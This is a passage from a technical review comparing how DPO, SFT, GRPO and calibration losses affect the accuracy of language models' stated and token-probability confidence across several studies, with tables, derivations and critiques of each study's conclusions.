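| CommonsenseQA | 72.4%, 0.258 | 73.4%, 0.259 | 73.1%, 0.233 |

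Parikh and colleagues conclude that DPO makes calibration worse on most of these tests. But ECE rose by more than half a percentage point only on SNLI, and it fell on Reward Bench 2. The average ECE over the five tests is about 0.25 both before and after DPO, while accuracy rose on every test.

The SFT model may already have been so overconfident that DPO could add little. On SNLI, it got 27.6% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.252, about what it would have if it were nearly certain of every answer. A likely reason for this overconfidence is that the model writes out its reasoning before giving the label. The reasoning already determines the label, so the label token's probability reveals little about whether the reasoning is sound.

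A clearer drawback of DPO appeared when they generated eight responses to each question and kept the one with the highest confidence. Averaged over the five tests, this gave 69.1% accuracy with the SFT model and 66.5% with the DPO model, even though the DPO model was more accurate when it gave a single answer. DPO seems to have made confidence less useful for choosing between answers, which a stable ECE would not reveal.

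#### A direct test of the derivation

*Know When You're Wrong* trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B with either SFT or DPO and measured its confidence from token probabilities in two ways. On four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all labels. On three maths and trivia tasks, it was a form of P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the possible replies. The averages over all seven tasks were as follows.

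| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper concludes that DPO degraded confidence, but its averages support this only for discrimination. DPO's calibration was far worse than SFT's but better than the untrained model's. The researchers attribute this improvement to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence stays near 100%. Higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA accuracy fell by about a point while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172.

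The preference pairs suggest another explanation. Some rejected a random wrong label or an empty string, but others were about correctness. In those, the prompt contained a question and an answer, and the preferred response was "Yes" if the answer was correct and "No" if it was not. This is the "high" and "low" case from the derivation, with β = 0.05, so DPO should raise the odds to the 20th power. Confidence should be close to 0 for answers that are usually wrong and close to 1 for answers that are usually right.

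The results on TriviaQA look much like this. The researchers sorted each model's answers by its own confidence and split them into ten equal groups. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average confidence for six of these groups.

| Group, from least to most confident | Before training: correct, confidence | SFT: correct, confidence | DPO: correct, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 21%, 0.00 | 8%, 0.17 | 16%, 0.00 |
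| 4th | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 27%, 0.00 |
| 5th | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 42%, 0.29 |
| 6th | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 62%, 1.00 |
| 8th | 82%, 1.00 | 91%, 0.86 | 87%, 1.00 |
| 10th | 94%, 1.00 | 98%, 0.94 | 88%, 1.00 |

The SFT model's confidence rises gradually with accuracy. The DPO model's confidence jumps from 0 to 1 between groups with 27% and 62% correct answers. The untrained model's confidence also jumps, but at a much lower accuracy, so its confidence is almost 1 for answers that are right only a third of the time. DPO moved the jump to around 50% accuracy, where logit(p) changes sign.

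The researchers note the new position of the jump but do not derive it. Their GRPO model, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts, shows a similar jump, so the pattern is not unique to DPO. That reward also favours whichever verdict is right more often.

The derivation doesn't explain the loss of discrimination. A higher p still gives higher log-odds, so the answers should stay in the same order. But on the GSM8K maths problems, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. In the nine most confident groups, average confidence was 1.000, and accuracy was between 93% and 98% with no clear trend. One possible cause is that DPO's gradient shrinks on widely separated pairs, so it does little to keep fairly safe answers apart from very safe ones.

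The starting model and the pairs both limit what this experiment shows about SFT followed by DPO. The instruction-tuned model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and no SFT stage had taught it graded confidence before DPO. Most of the pairs contained no uncertainty to learn, because the right label or the real answer was always preferred.

The SFT result also depended on the training text. For the maths problems, the researchers trained on correct solutions the model had written itself, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. When they used the dataset's own solutions instead, accuracy fell to 83.1%.

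#### A stated verdict

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, measured a stated confidence with only two levels. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve GSM8K problems, then check each of its answers and write PASS or FAIL. They ran two versions of DPO, both with β = 0.1 and no SFT stage. One used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and the other used pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and sample sizes.

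| | Before training | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 291 of 350 (83.1%) | 303 of 350 (86.6%) | 209 of 250 (83.6%) |
| Own errors marked FAIL | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) |
| Correct answers marked FAIL | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |
| Correct verdicts | 292 of 350 (83.4%) | 293 of 350 (83.7%) | 219 of 250 (87.6%) |

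Both versions made the model flag fewer of its own errors, which Nikazad and Ramanujan interpret as a rise in confidence. After training on verdicts, though, a larger share of the verdicts were correct. About two-thirds of the answers marked FAIL were wrong (19 of 28), compared with about half before training (40 of 79). This fits the derivation. If DPO pushes the model towards the more likely verdict, it should write FAIL only when an answer is probably wrong. An answer with a 40% chance of being wrong then gets a PASS, so the user isn't told about that chance.

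Training on solutions had no such benefit. Those pairs contained no verdicts, but the model still flagged fewer errors. Only 21 of the 52 answers it marked FAIL were wrong. With two possible verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of errors marked FAIL and the share of correct answers marked PASS. AUROC was about 0.77 before training, 0.67 after training on solutions and 0.71 after training on verdicts.

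The samples are small. The drops in flagged errors were measured on 41 to 59 mistakes per model and are only a little over two standard errors. The 3.5-point gain in accuracy from training on solutions could easily be due to chance.

### Adding a calibration loss

If the preference pairs don't contain the right probability, a second loss can supply it. Xiao and colleagues follow DPO with calibration-aware fine-tuning, a short round of supervised training on the correct letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Its cross-entropy loss again pushes the model's probabilities towards true frequencies, which preference training does not do.

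For the Tulu version of Llama, this cut ECE from 0.195 to 0.024 and raised accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069 and accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.0%. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number and leaves its answers unchanged, gave nearly the same ECE on ARC-Challenge (0.068), but did less well on questions like those in the training set (0.113).

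A second version also trains on the text of the questions. Accuracy then rose to 83.4% on questions like those in the training set, but only to 79.9% on ARC-Challenge. To limit overconfidence, this version adds a loss that sorts answers into bins by confidence and pulls each bin's confidence towards its accuracy.

The added loss had no clear net benefit at the weight Xiao and colleagues chose. In the Llama model, it lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 83.4% and left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.090 compared with 0.088 without it. ECE also barely changed in two of the other three models. In the third, Vicuna 7B, ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%. When they trained Llama on the calibration loss alone, ECE was almost zero, but accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

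They explain such trade-offs with an accuracy threshold. Below it, a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and above it the two goals conflict. They do not know where the threshold lies for a given model. The argument also concerns confidence measured by token probabilities, which also determine the answer. A model that states its confidence can change the number without changing the answer, so the conflict need not arise.

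#### Calibration during DPO

Parikh and colleagues add their calibration loss during DPO instead of afterwards. For each token of the preferred response, the loss is:

$$\tilde z\,(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)\,c$$

Here c is the probability of the token the model considers most likely, and z̃ stands in for the chance that this token is correct. z̃ is σ applied to the probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor. For rejected responses, 1 − z̃ replaces z̃. The training loss is the DPO loss plus the terms for chosen and rejected responses, weighted by λ.

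In their results table, ECE was lower than with plain DPO on all five tests, by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose on three tests and fell by at most 1.3 points on the other two. Picking the most confident of eight responses gave an average accuracy of 76.2%, against 66.5% for plain DPO. When they trained on MMLU and tested on the other datasets, ECE was again lower than with plain DPO on all five. Some of those tests are hard to interpret, however. On the four-option Reward Bench 2, all the fine-tuned models scored below 17%, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

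Parikh and colleagues' loss is linear in the confidence c, so for a fixed z̃ its minimum is at one end of the scale. Their explanation for the improvement, that the loss is lowest when confidence matches the chance of being correct, is therefore wrong. With a 70% chance of being correct, the loss is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1. Any z̃ above 0.5 pushes confidence towards 1, much as DPO does in the "high" and "low" case.

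They also prove that the average of this kind of loss is never smaller than ECE, but lowering this upper bound doesn't always lower ECE. In the same example, raising the stated confidence from 0.7 to 1 reduces the bound from 0.42 to 0.30 but increases ECE from 0 to 0.3.

The term for rejected responses may explain the benefit. It lowers confidence in tokens of a rejected response that the model would have written itself, which could restrain DPO. The researchers also tried a cross-entropy loss with the same z̃, whose minimum does lie at c = z̃. Its average ECE was 0.221, close to the 0.212 of their own method, but it lowered accuracy on Reward Bench 2 by 5.2 points.

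#### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) gives uncertain pairs less weight in the DPO loss, down to a minimum of 0.05. The method breaks a response down into a small graph of claims and the links that support them, repeats this several times, and checks each claim with a separate verifier model. A pair gets a lower weight if the graphs vary or the verifier is unsure. The method also adds a reward for factual and well-structured reasoning to the margin.

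All the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and started from the same supervised training. Averaged across tasks, ECE was 0.112 after SFT, 0.101 after DPO and 0.087 after TUR-DPO, and the Brier score fell from 0.211 to 0.198 to 0.189. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 58.7% to 62.8% on GSM8K, and from 38.5% to 41.8% to 45.1% on open-domain questions. Ordinary DPO improved both calibration and accuracy relative to SFT, unlike in the other studies.

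The weighting seems to account for most of the calibration gain over plain DPO. Using only the weights, without the added reward, gave an ECE of 0.091 and a GSM8K accuracy of 58.9%, close to plain DPO's accuracy. Using only the reward gave an ECE of 0.105 and an accuracy of 60.3%. Swapping the winner and loser in 20% of the pairs raised ECE to 0.139 with plain DPO and to 0.108 with TUR-DPO.

These figures provide little evidence about stated confidence, or even token-probability confidence, because Abas and colleagues computed ECE and the Brier score from the verifier's probabilities and, where available, the confidence of a model acting as judge. A better score can therefore mean that the verifier predicts the correctness of the trained model's answers more accurately, even if the model is no better at recognising its own errors. The weights also come from a verifier, so training may favour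 responses that this kind of verifier handles well. When the researchers used a different verifier for the weights, the overall trends were the same, and they corrected a small shift in calibration by rescaling.

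## What happens when the two responses differ only in stated confidence?

Much of the evidence so far comes from pairs that compare a better answer with a worse one. Researchers can train stated confidence more directly by using the same answer in both responses and changing only the confidence, as in "897. Confidence: 90%" and "897. Confidence: 30%". The answer then cancels out of the DPO loss, so training acts directly only on the confidence statement.

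### Why the answer cancels

The log-probability of a response is the log-probability of its answer a plus that of the confidence c that follows. Let Δ(a) be the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, and Δ(c | a) the change for a confidence statement after that answer. The margin in the DPO loss is then:

$$m = \bigl[\Delta(a) + \Delta(c_w \mid a)\bigr] - \bigl[\Delta(a) + \Delta(c_l \mid a)\bigr] = \Delta(c_w \mid a) - \Delta(c_l \mid a)$$

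Δ(a) is in both brackets, so it cancels, and so does its gradient. Nothing in the loss directly makes "897" more or less likely.

Wrong answers are safer to train on when the two responses differ only in stated confidence. SFT on "887. Confidence: 20%" makes the wrong answer 887 more likely, unless the loss leaves out the answer's tokens. A DPO pair that ranks "887. Confidence: 20%" above "887. Confidence: 90%" doesn't directly make 887 more likely, because both responses contain it. The pairs can therefore include as many wrong answers as right ones without pushing the model towards getting half its answers wrong.

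As with any DPO pair, the preferred confidence can become less likely even as the loss falls. The lost probability then goes to other percentages or other text. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this "preferred-token erosion" in *TAB-PO*. They trained models to extract structured records from text, using pairs that often differed in only a few label tokens. They counter the erosion by adding a supervised loss on tokens of the preferred response to which the model still assigns low probability. This loss might also protect confidence tokens, but their experiments did not involve stated confidence.

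### How strictly the studies hold the answer fixed

The cancellation is exact only for text before the first difference between the two responses. Later text doesn't cancel, even if the wording is identical, because its probability depends on what came before it. In "90% sure: 897", for example, the answer follows the confidence, so it stays in the loss.

Preference training can change the answers even when the terms for the shared answer tokens cancel exactly, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. When Jang and colleagues applied SFT to the confidence tokens alone, the model's answers became longer and slightly more accurate.

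#### Only a percentage in the response

The strictest design puts the answer in the prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, trained four models that answer questions about pictures. The prompt contains a picture, a question, an answer and a request to state how certain that answer is, and the response is just a percentage.

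Each target is a percentage c chosen at random. Noise is added to the part of the picture that shows the object the question is about, with none when c is 100% and the most when c is 0%. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to respond with c. The preference stage then ranks c above 100% − c, so if the target is 80%, the rejected response is 20%.

The preference stage uses SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model:

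$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \gamma\bigr)\bigr], \qquad s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so s(y) is the response's average log-probability per token, and γ is a target margin. Zhao and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1. If the responses contained the same answer but differed in length, dividing by length would stop the answer's log-probabilities from cancelling, because they would have more weight in the shorter response. Putting the answer in the prompt avoids this problem.

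The pairs are crude, however, because 80% is compared only with 20%, never with 60% or 90%. When the target is 50%, the two responses are identical, so the model learns nothing from them. The target also reflects how much noise the researchers added rather than how often answers about such a picture are correct. A model could learn these targets perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it recognises most objects even through heavy noise.

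#### A score after every sentence

Zhang and colleagues pair a passage containing the grader's scores with the same passage containing random scores. They draw each random score from the ten values the grader did not give.

The first sentence's contribution to the DPO loss cancels exactly, but the second sentence's does not, because it follows a different score in each response. If the first sentence is scored 9 in the preferred response and 2 in the rejected one, DPO makes the second sentence more likely after a 9 and less likely after a 2. Part of the update is therefore spent on text that both responses share, which Fodeh and colleagues call "gradient dilution".

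Later scores also depend on earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores from the DPO version of Llama 3 8B, its Brier score rose from 0.060 to 0.072. Some of the increase may be due to the unfamiliar format, since every training passage had a score after each sentence.

The random scores determine what these pairs can teach. Take a group of sentences that the model can't tell apart, and let g(k) be the share of them with grade k. Score k beats score j when the grade is k and the random draw is j, which happens with a frequency proportional to g(k). The reverse happens with a frequency proportional to g(j). The win rate of k over j is therefore g(k)/(g(k) + g(j)), and for a single sentence the DPO loss is lowest when:

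$$\pi_\theta(k) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\, g(k)^{1/\beta}$$

This follows from the loss and is not an experimental result. Suppose 40% of the sentences have a grade of 10, 30% an 8, 20% a 5 and 10% a 0, for an average of 7.4. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all scores equal probability, the trained model learns the most common grade rather than the average, and writes "10" about 95% of the time.

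With unlimited training, the model's probabilities under SFT should approach g(k), so its most probable score should also be the most common grade. Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable output, so the two methods should then state much the same scores.

If DPO does better after one epoch, a likely reason is that more of its training signal concerns the scores. The SFT loss covers the whole passage, roughly 130 words with about six scores. In the DPO loss, the sentences largely cancel because they are the same in both responses. SFT on the scores alone would test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a run.

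#### Rewritten reasons for the confidence

Liu and Wang keep the claims fixed but change the reasoning about them. Their models first think through an answer and explain how sure they are of each claim. They then list the claims one by one, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training has four stages:

1. SFT uses 2,987 outputs written by Llama 3.1 8B itself, after a larger model has corrected the confidence in them.
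2. A round of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) follows. This reinforcement learning method samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here the model earns a reward for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
3. For DPO, the model writes four outputs per prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected response. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrites the confidence and the reasons for it to fit the fact-checker's verdicts, leaving the claims unchanged. The rewritten output is the preferred response.
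4. A second round of GRPO rewards correct claims. Each claim costs 0.6 and a correct one earns 1, so adding a claim pays off only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. The update skips the tokens that express confidence.

Liu and Wang argue that the DPO pairs isolate confidence because both responses make the same claims. The pairs isolate it less strictly than the other two designs do. The claims follow different reasoning in the two responses, so they don't cancel exactly. The larger model also wrote part of every preferred response and no part of the rejected ones, so training can lower the DPO loss by making the model imitate the larger model's style as well as by improving its stated confidence.

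#### Uncertainty in place of a claim

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses uncertainty in words and doesn't hold the content fixed. GPT-4o splits a response into single claims, checks them against web pages or Wikipedia, and rewrites some of them. For example, it might change "She was born on August 15, 1974" to "I am not sure when she was born". It then combines the claims into fluent text.

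Each response has three versions. In the best version, GPT-4o replaces incorrect claims with statements of uncertainty. The middle version is the original. In the worst version, GPT-4o replaces correct claims with statements of uncertainty and leaves the errors in place. SFT uses only the best version, and DPO uses all three possible pairs.

Nothing cancels where the versions differ, because the statement of uncertainty replaces the claim. When the best version is preferred to the original, DPO directly makes the model less likely to state the false birth date. These pairs therefore train the model on what to claim as well as when to be unsure.

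### Calibration and discrimination after training

Zhang and colleagues tested their models with iterative tagging and free-form tagging. In iterative tagging, the model adds scores to a fixed passage that the untrained model wrote. In free-form tagging, it writes and scores its own passage. Iterative tagging allows a fairer comparison because every model scores the same sentences.

Factual correctness is graded from 0 to 10 in these tests, so AUROC doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues measured discrimination with the Spearman correlation instead, which is 1 if the scores rank the sentences in the same order as the grades and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the Brier score, ECE and the Spearman correlation, in that order, on their main test set. All three versions began with the same epoch of SFT.

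| Model and passages | More SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fixed | 0.091, 0.152, 0.51 | 0.060, 0.050, 0.60 | 0.057, 0.025, 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, own | 0.089, 0.151, 0.59 | 0.063, 0.054, 0.62 | 0.060, 0.082, 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed | 0.080, 0.122, 0.36 | 0.041, 0.013, 0.52 | 0.073, 0.056, 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, own | 0.073, 0.116, 0.57 | 0.045, 0.022, 0.55 | 0.043, 0.046, 0.56 |

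DPO gave a much lower ECE and Brier score than additional SFT in all four rows. Its effect on discrimination was less consistent. Rank correlation was clearly higher with DPO for both models on fixed passages, but slightly lower on Gemma's own passages, so DPO improved only calibration there.

The untrained Llama model had an ECE of 0.060, only slightly worse than the DPO model's 0.050. But its rank correlation was only 0.09, so its scores were almost useless for finding errors. SFT trained it to rank sentences but made its ECE much higher, and DPO then lowered the ECE without losing that ability. Untrained Gemma had an ECE of 0.263, so its calibration improved far more.

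The same kind of grader produced both the targets and the test results, which favours models that have learned its grading tendencies. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 312 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.88 between GPT-4o and the people's average, and 0.91 between the two people. GPT-4o therefore ranks sentences much as people do, but its grades could still be too high or too low on average. The scores also transferred to other datasets.

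A model's stated scores miss some of the available information about its errors. LUQ, an older method, estimates confidence from how well several sampled passages agree. Averaging its estimate with the DPO model's score made it easier to find doubtful sentences, raising the rank correlation for Llama from 0.62 to 0.64. But the averaged score was less accurate as a probability, and the Brier score nearly doubled, from 0.063 to 0.119.

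#### Better ranking without better calibration

After each training stage, Liu and Wang measured stated confidence on single claims, which are either correct or not. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training so far | FactBench: ECE, Brier, AUROC | Biographies: ECE, Brier, AUROC | LongFact: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.137, 0.184, 0.563 | 0.361, 0.395, 0.620 | 0.655 |
| + GRPO for format | 0.157, 0.200, 0.605 | 0.438, 0.446, 0.618 | 0.598 |
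| + DPO on confidence | 0.159, 0.214, 0.648 | 0.195, 0.266, 0.688 | 0.656 |
| + GRPO for factuality | 0.136, 0.195, 0.667 | 0.189, 0.268, 0.676 | 0.669 |

On FactBench, the DPO stage improved discrimination but not calibration. Even after all four stages, the Brier score was worse than after SFT alone.

The preferred confidences may explain this pattern. Each is based on the verdict for a single claim, and is above 0.8 if the claim is supported and near 0 if it is unsupported. As in the "high" and "low" case, DPO then pushes the model to give a high number nearly every time for claims that are usually correct. This can improve the ranking of claims while making the numbers too extreme. Liu and Wang did not test this explanation.

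After DPO, the model's stated confidence appears to be less accurate as a probability than a constant guess. On FactBench, 82.5% of its claims were correct. If that figure covers the same claims as the Brier score, stating 82.5% every time would have scored about 0.144, well below the model's 0.214 (lower is better). The model's confidence does distinguish right from wrong claims to some extent, which a constant can't do, but it needs recalibrating before anyone uses it as a probability.

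On biographies, DPO improved all three measures, and ECE fell by 24 percentage points. But the share of correct claims rose by about 15 points in the same stage, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model was overconfident at every level and both figures cover the same claims, higher accuracy explains almost two-thirds of the fall in ECE.

The untrained model's token probabilities were at least as good on this test, with an ECE of 0.124, a Brier score of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.691. Liu and Wang attribute the good calibration to low accuracy combined with uniformly low confidence, but that can't explain an AUROC as high as the trained models'.

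On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, DPO raised AUROC from 0.598 to 0.656. This only returned AUROC to its level after SFT, because the first round of GRPO had lowered it. The final pipeline reached 0.669.

Liu and Wang repeated the training with Qwen3 4B and reported results after SFT and after the whole pipeline. AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.625 on LongFact and from 0.568 to 0.672 on biographies. The effect of DPO alone on this model is unknown.

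The targets may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' preferred scores take eleven values and often fall in the middle of the scale, while Liu and Wang's are mostly near the ends. Liu and Wang also built every pair from the worst-calibrated of four outputs, so the pairs overrepresent the model's worst calibration errors. Neither study varied these choices.

#### Confidence about pictures

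Zhao and colleagues found a lower ECE after both stages in all 20 combinations of model and test, but the remaining calibration errors were often large. On the hardest version of POPE, which tests whether an object is in a picture, ECE fell from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2. On questions about an object's attributes, Qwen-VL's Brier score fell from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. Such large errors are unsurprising because the targets measured noise rather than correctness.

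Discrimination improved more. For each question, Zhao and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in every possible answer and checked whether the correct one got the highest number. On the same version of POPE, the share of questions where it did rose from 4% to 72% for Qwen2-VL. The 4% is far below chance for yes-or-no questions, possibly because the untrained model gave both answers the same confidence and ties were counted as errors.

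Stated confidence also moved closer to the model's token probabilities, although this was not a training objective. The rank correlation between the two rose in every test. For Qwen2-VL, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 on the hardest version of POPE. These tests used pictures, and their prompts and targets differed from those in the text-only studies. The results therefore show that pairs differing only in stated confidence can work in another setting, but not how large the gain would be for text.

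#### Uncertainty in words

Yang and colleagues can't compute ECE because their models either make a claim or express uncertainty. They turn each uncertain statement into a short question for the model to answer. They count the uncertainty as justified if the answer is wrong and the statement is specific, such as "I am not sure when she was born". The table gives the share of uncertain statements that were justified.

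| Model | Training | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 77.1% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT + DPO | 80.7% | 54.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 69.7% | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT + DPO | 70.9% | 47.5% | 52.8% |

DPO improved this share in every case, though only slightly for Llama on two of the three tests. It also made Mistral state uncertainty more often, for example 5.4 times per response on LongFact, up from 3.3. The extra statements were therefore at least as well placed as those Mistral made before DPO.

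The high percentages on biographies are less impressive than they look, because about 61% of the claims in Mistral's original biographies were false and even uncertainty expressed at random would often have been justified. On LongFact only 14% of claims were false, so 54.6% is much better than chance, though nearly half of the uncertain statements there were still unjustified. The measure also excludes false claims stated without doubt, so it doesn't show what share of the errors a reader would be warned about.

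The DPO stage worked better with pairs made from the model's own responses. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on pairs made from Mistral's responses instead, the share of justified uncertainty fell by 2 to 3 points on all three tests. After SFT alone, using Mistral's responses lowered the share on two tests and raised it on the third. Pairs based on Mistral's errors train Llama to express uncertainty on questions that Mistral gets wrong, some of which Llama may answer correctly.

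#### Preference training without SFT

In both studies that left out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation alone worked poorly. Yang and colleagues report that a model trained with only DPO did not express uncertainty effectively. Zhao and colleagues tested each stage separately on Qwen2-VL. SimPO alone brought almost no improvement, and SFT alone brought a moderate improvement but remained well behind the two stages together.

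This fits the view that a preference loss mainly shifts probability between statements the model already makes. The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is the cleaner of the two because their responses contain only a stated confidence.

### DPO compared with GRPO

GRPO scores the model's own responses during training, so a reward for calibration can replace the preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO, as did Liu and Wang, but the two groups reached different conclusions.

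In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO and DPO performed about equally well. DPO had the lower ECE in three of the four comparisons in their table, while GRPO had the better Brier score and the higher rank correlation in three of four. Most of the differences were small.

The two methods had different graders, however. GPT-4o graded the passages for DPO, but it was too expensive to use throughout GRPO training, so a frozen copy of Llama, the model being trained, graded them instead. When DPO used labels from a frozen Llama too, instead of GPT-4o's, GRPO did better on fixed passages, with a Brier score of 0.057 against 0.072 for DPO and an ECE of 0.025 against 0.098. On the model's own passages, GRPO again had the better Brier score, but ECE was about the same.

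The form of the reward strongly affected calibration. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic reward, but also tried rewards based on the squared and the absolute difference between score and grade. ECE on fixed passages was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with the squared one and 0.108 with the absolute one.

They attribute the logarithmic reward's advantage partly to its being a proper scoring rule. But the squared reward is also a proper scoring rule, so this can't explain the gap between the two rewards. A better explanation is that the logarithmic reward penalises confident errors more harshly. Raising a false sentence's score from 8 to 9 increases the logarithmic penalty by 43% and the squared penalty by 27%.

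Liu and Wang used a squared reward and concluded that GRPO is unsuited to calibration. The table gives their results on FactBench after SFT and the first round of GRPO. The GRPO versions in the table used 16 sampled outputs per prompt and gave extra weight to the less common kind of claim, which was usually the incorrect kind.

| Next stage | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
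| GRPO for calibration | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| GRPO for calibration and factuality together | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| DPO on confidence | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |

DPO was the best of these only on AUROC. Both GRPO versions had a lower ECE and a better Brier score. Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight because a model can get a good ECE by always stating its average accuracy. This objection is fair for ECE but weaker for the Brier score, which also rewards separating right claims from wrong ones.

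They attribute GRPO's weak discrimination to its comparison of outputs that make different claims. Suppose one output makes a correct claim at 90% confidence and another makes an incorrect claim at 60%. With a reward of one minus the squared error, they score 0.99 and 0.64. GRPO then reinforces the first output, including its high confidence, mainly because its claim happened to be correct. In a DPO pair, both responses make the same claims with different confidences, so neither can be preferred for having more correct claims.

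The training results support this account. When GRPO trained calibration and factuality together, the calibration reward rose and fell with the factuality reward, and about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Sampling 16 outputs per prompt instead of four raised AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.620.

But Zhang and colleagues' GRPO model was also trained by comparing whole passages with different sentences, and it learned to rank them about as well as the DPO model did. So comparing different claims doesn't always prevent GRPO from teaching confidence. The squared reward may partly explain Liu and Wang's result, since it was also the weaker choice in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

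Liu and Wang also gave DPO and GRPO different information in their comparison. For DPO, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote out a better confidence estimate and the reasons for it, while GRPO received only a number for each output. Some of DPO's advantage in AUROC may come from those written reasons rather than from the preference loss.

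## What happens when preferences come from a listener, human ratings or the model's own probabilities?

The preference pairs in the previous section came mostly from checking answers against facts and preferring the stated confidence that matched the result. Other studies choose the preferred response by how convincing it sounds to a listener, by ratings of the whole response, or by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The last two methods need no answer key, but they may teach the model to state something other than its chance of being correct.

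### How sure a response sounds

A response can sound sure without stating a confidence. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, noticed that models often back up trivia answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. They therefore trained models on the effect a response has on a listener. One language model acts as the speaker and another as the listener:

1. The speaker, Mistral 7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. The prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident it is.
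2. The researchers check each final answer against the answer key.
3. The listener, also Mistral 7B, reads each response with the answer blanked out. Its instructions are to pretend to know nothing about the world and to decide from the phrasing alone whether to accept the answer.
4. The listener's probability of accepting serves as the confidence. If it is above 0.66, the median in the training data, the answer counts as accepted.
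5. The researchers pair up responses to the same question and run DPO.

Blanking out the answer matters because the listener otherwise accepted most of what the same model had written.

The best outcomes are a tie between a correct answer that the listener accepts and an incorrect one that the listener rejects. A correct answer that the listener rejects comes next, and an incorrect answer that the listener accepts comes last. This ranking produces five kinds of pair. In the table, "sure" means the listener accepted the answer and "unsure" means the listener rejected it.

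| Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Correct, sure | Correct, unsure |
| Incorrect, unsure | Incorrect, sure |
| Correct, sure | Incorrect, sure |
| Incorrect, unsure | Correct, unsure |
| Correct, unsure | Incorrect, sure |

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 2,757 pairs of each of the five kinds, or 13,785 in total. Three of the kinds pair a sure response with an unsure one, and the unsure response is preferred in two of them. This imbalance arises because they rank underconfidence above overconfidence. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the pairs comparing them would disappear, and sure and unsure responses would each be preferred in half of the remaining sure-unsure pairs.

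DPO uses only this order of preference, but a later test with people assigned points to each outcome. A listener earned 1 point for accepting a correct answer or rejecting an incorrect one, lost 0.5 for rejecting a correct answer, and lost 1 for accepting an incorrect one. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, accepting it earns 2p − 1 points on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5p. Accepting therefore earns more than rejecting only if p is above 57%. The threshold would be 50% if the listener lost 1 point for either mistake.

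The fourth kind of pair ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one. It teaches the model to use unsure phrasing only for incorrect answers, but it also directly makes an incorrect answer more likely, because the answers don't cancel as they do when two responses differ only in stated confidence.

#### Results with a simulated listener

LACIE has no supervised stage of its own. The researchers trained a base version and a chat version of each model. The chat versions come closest to SFT followed by DPO because they had already gone through instruction tuning, although that tuning was general and did not specifically teach them to express calibrated confidence.

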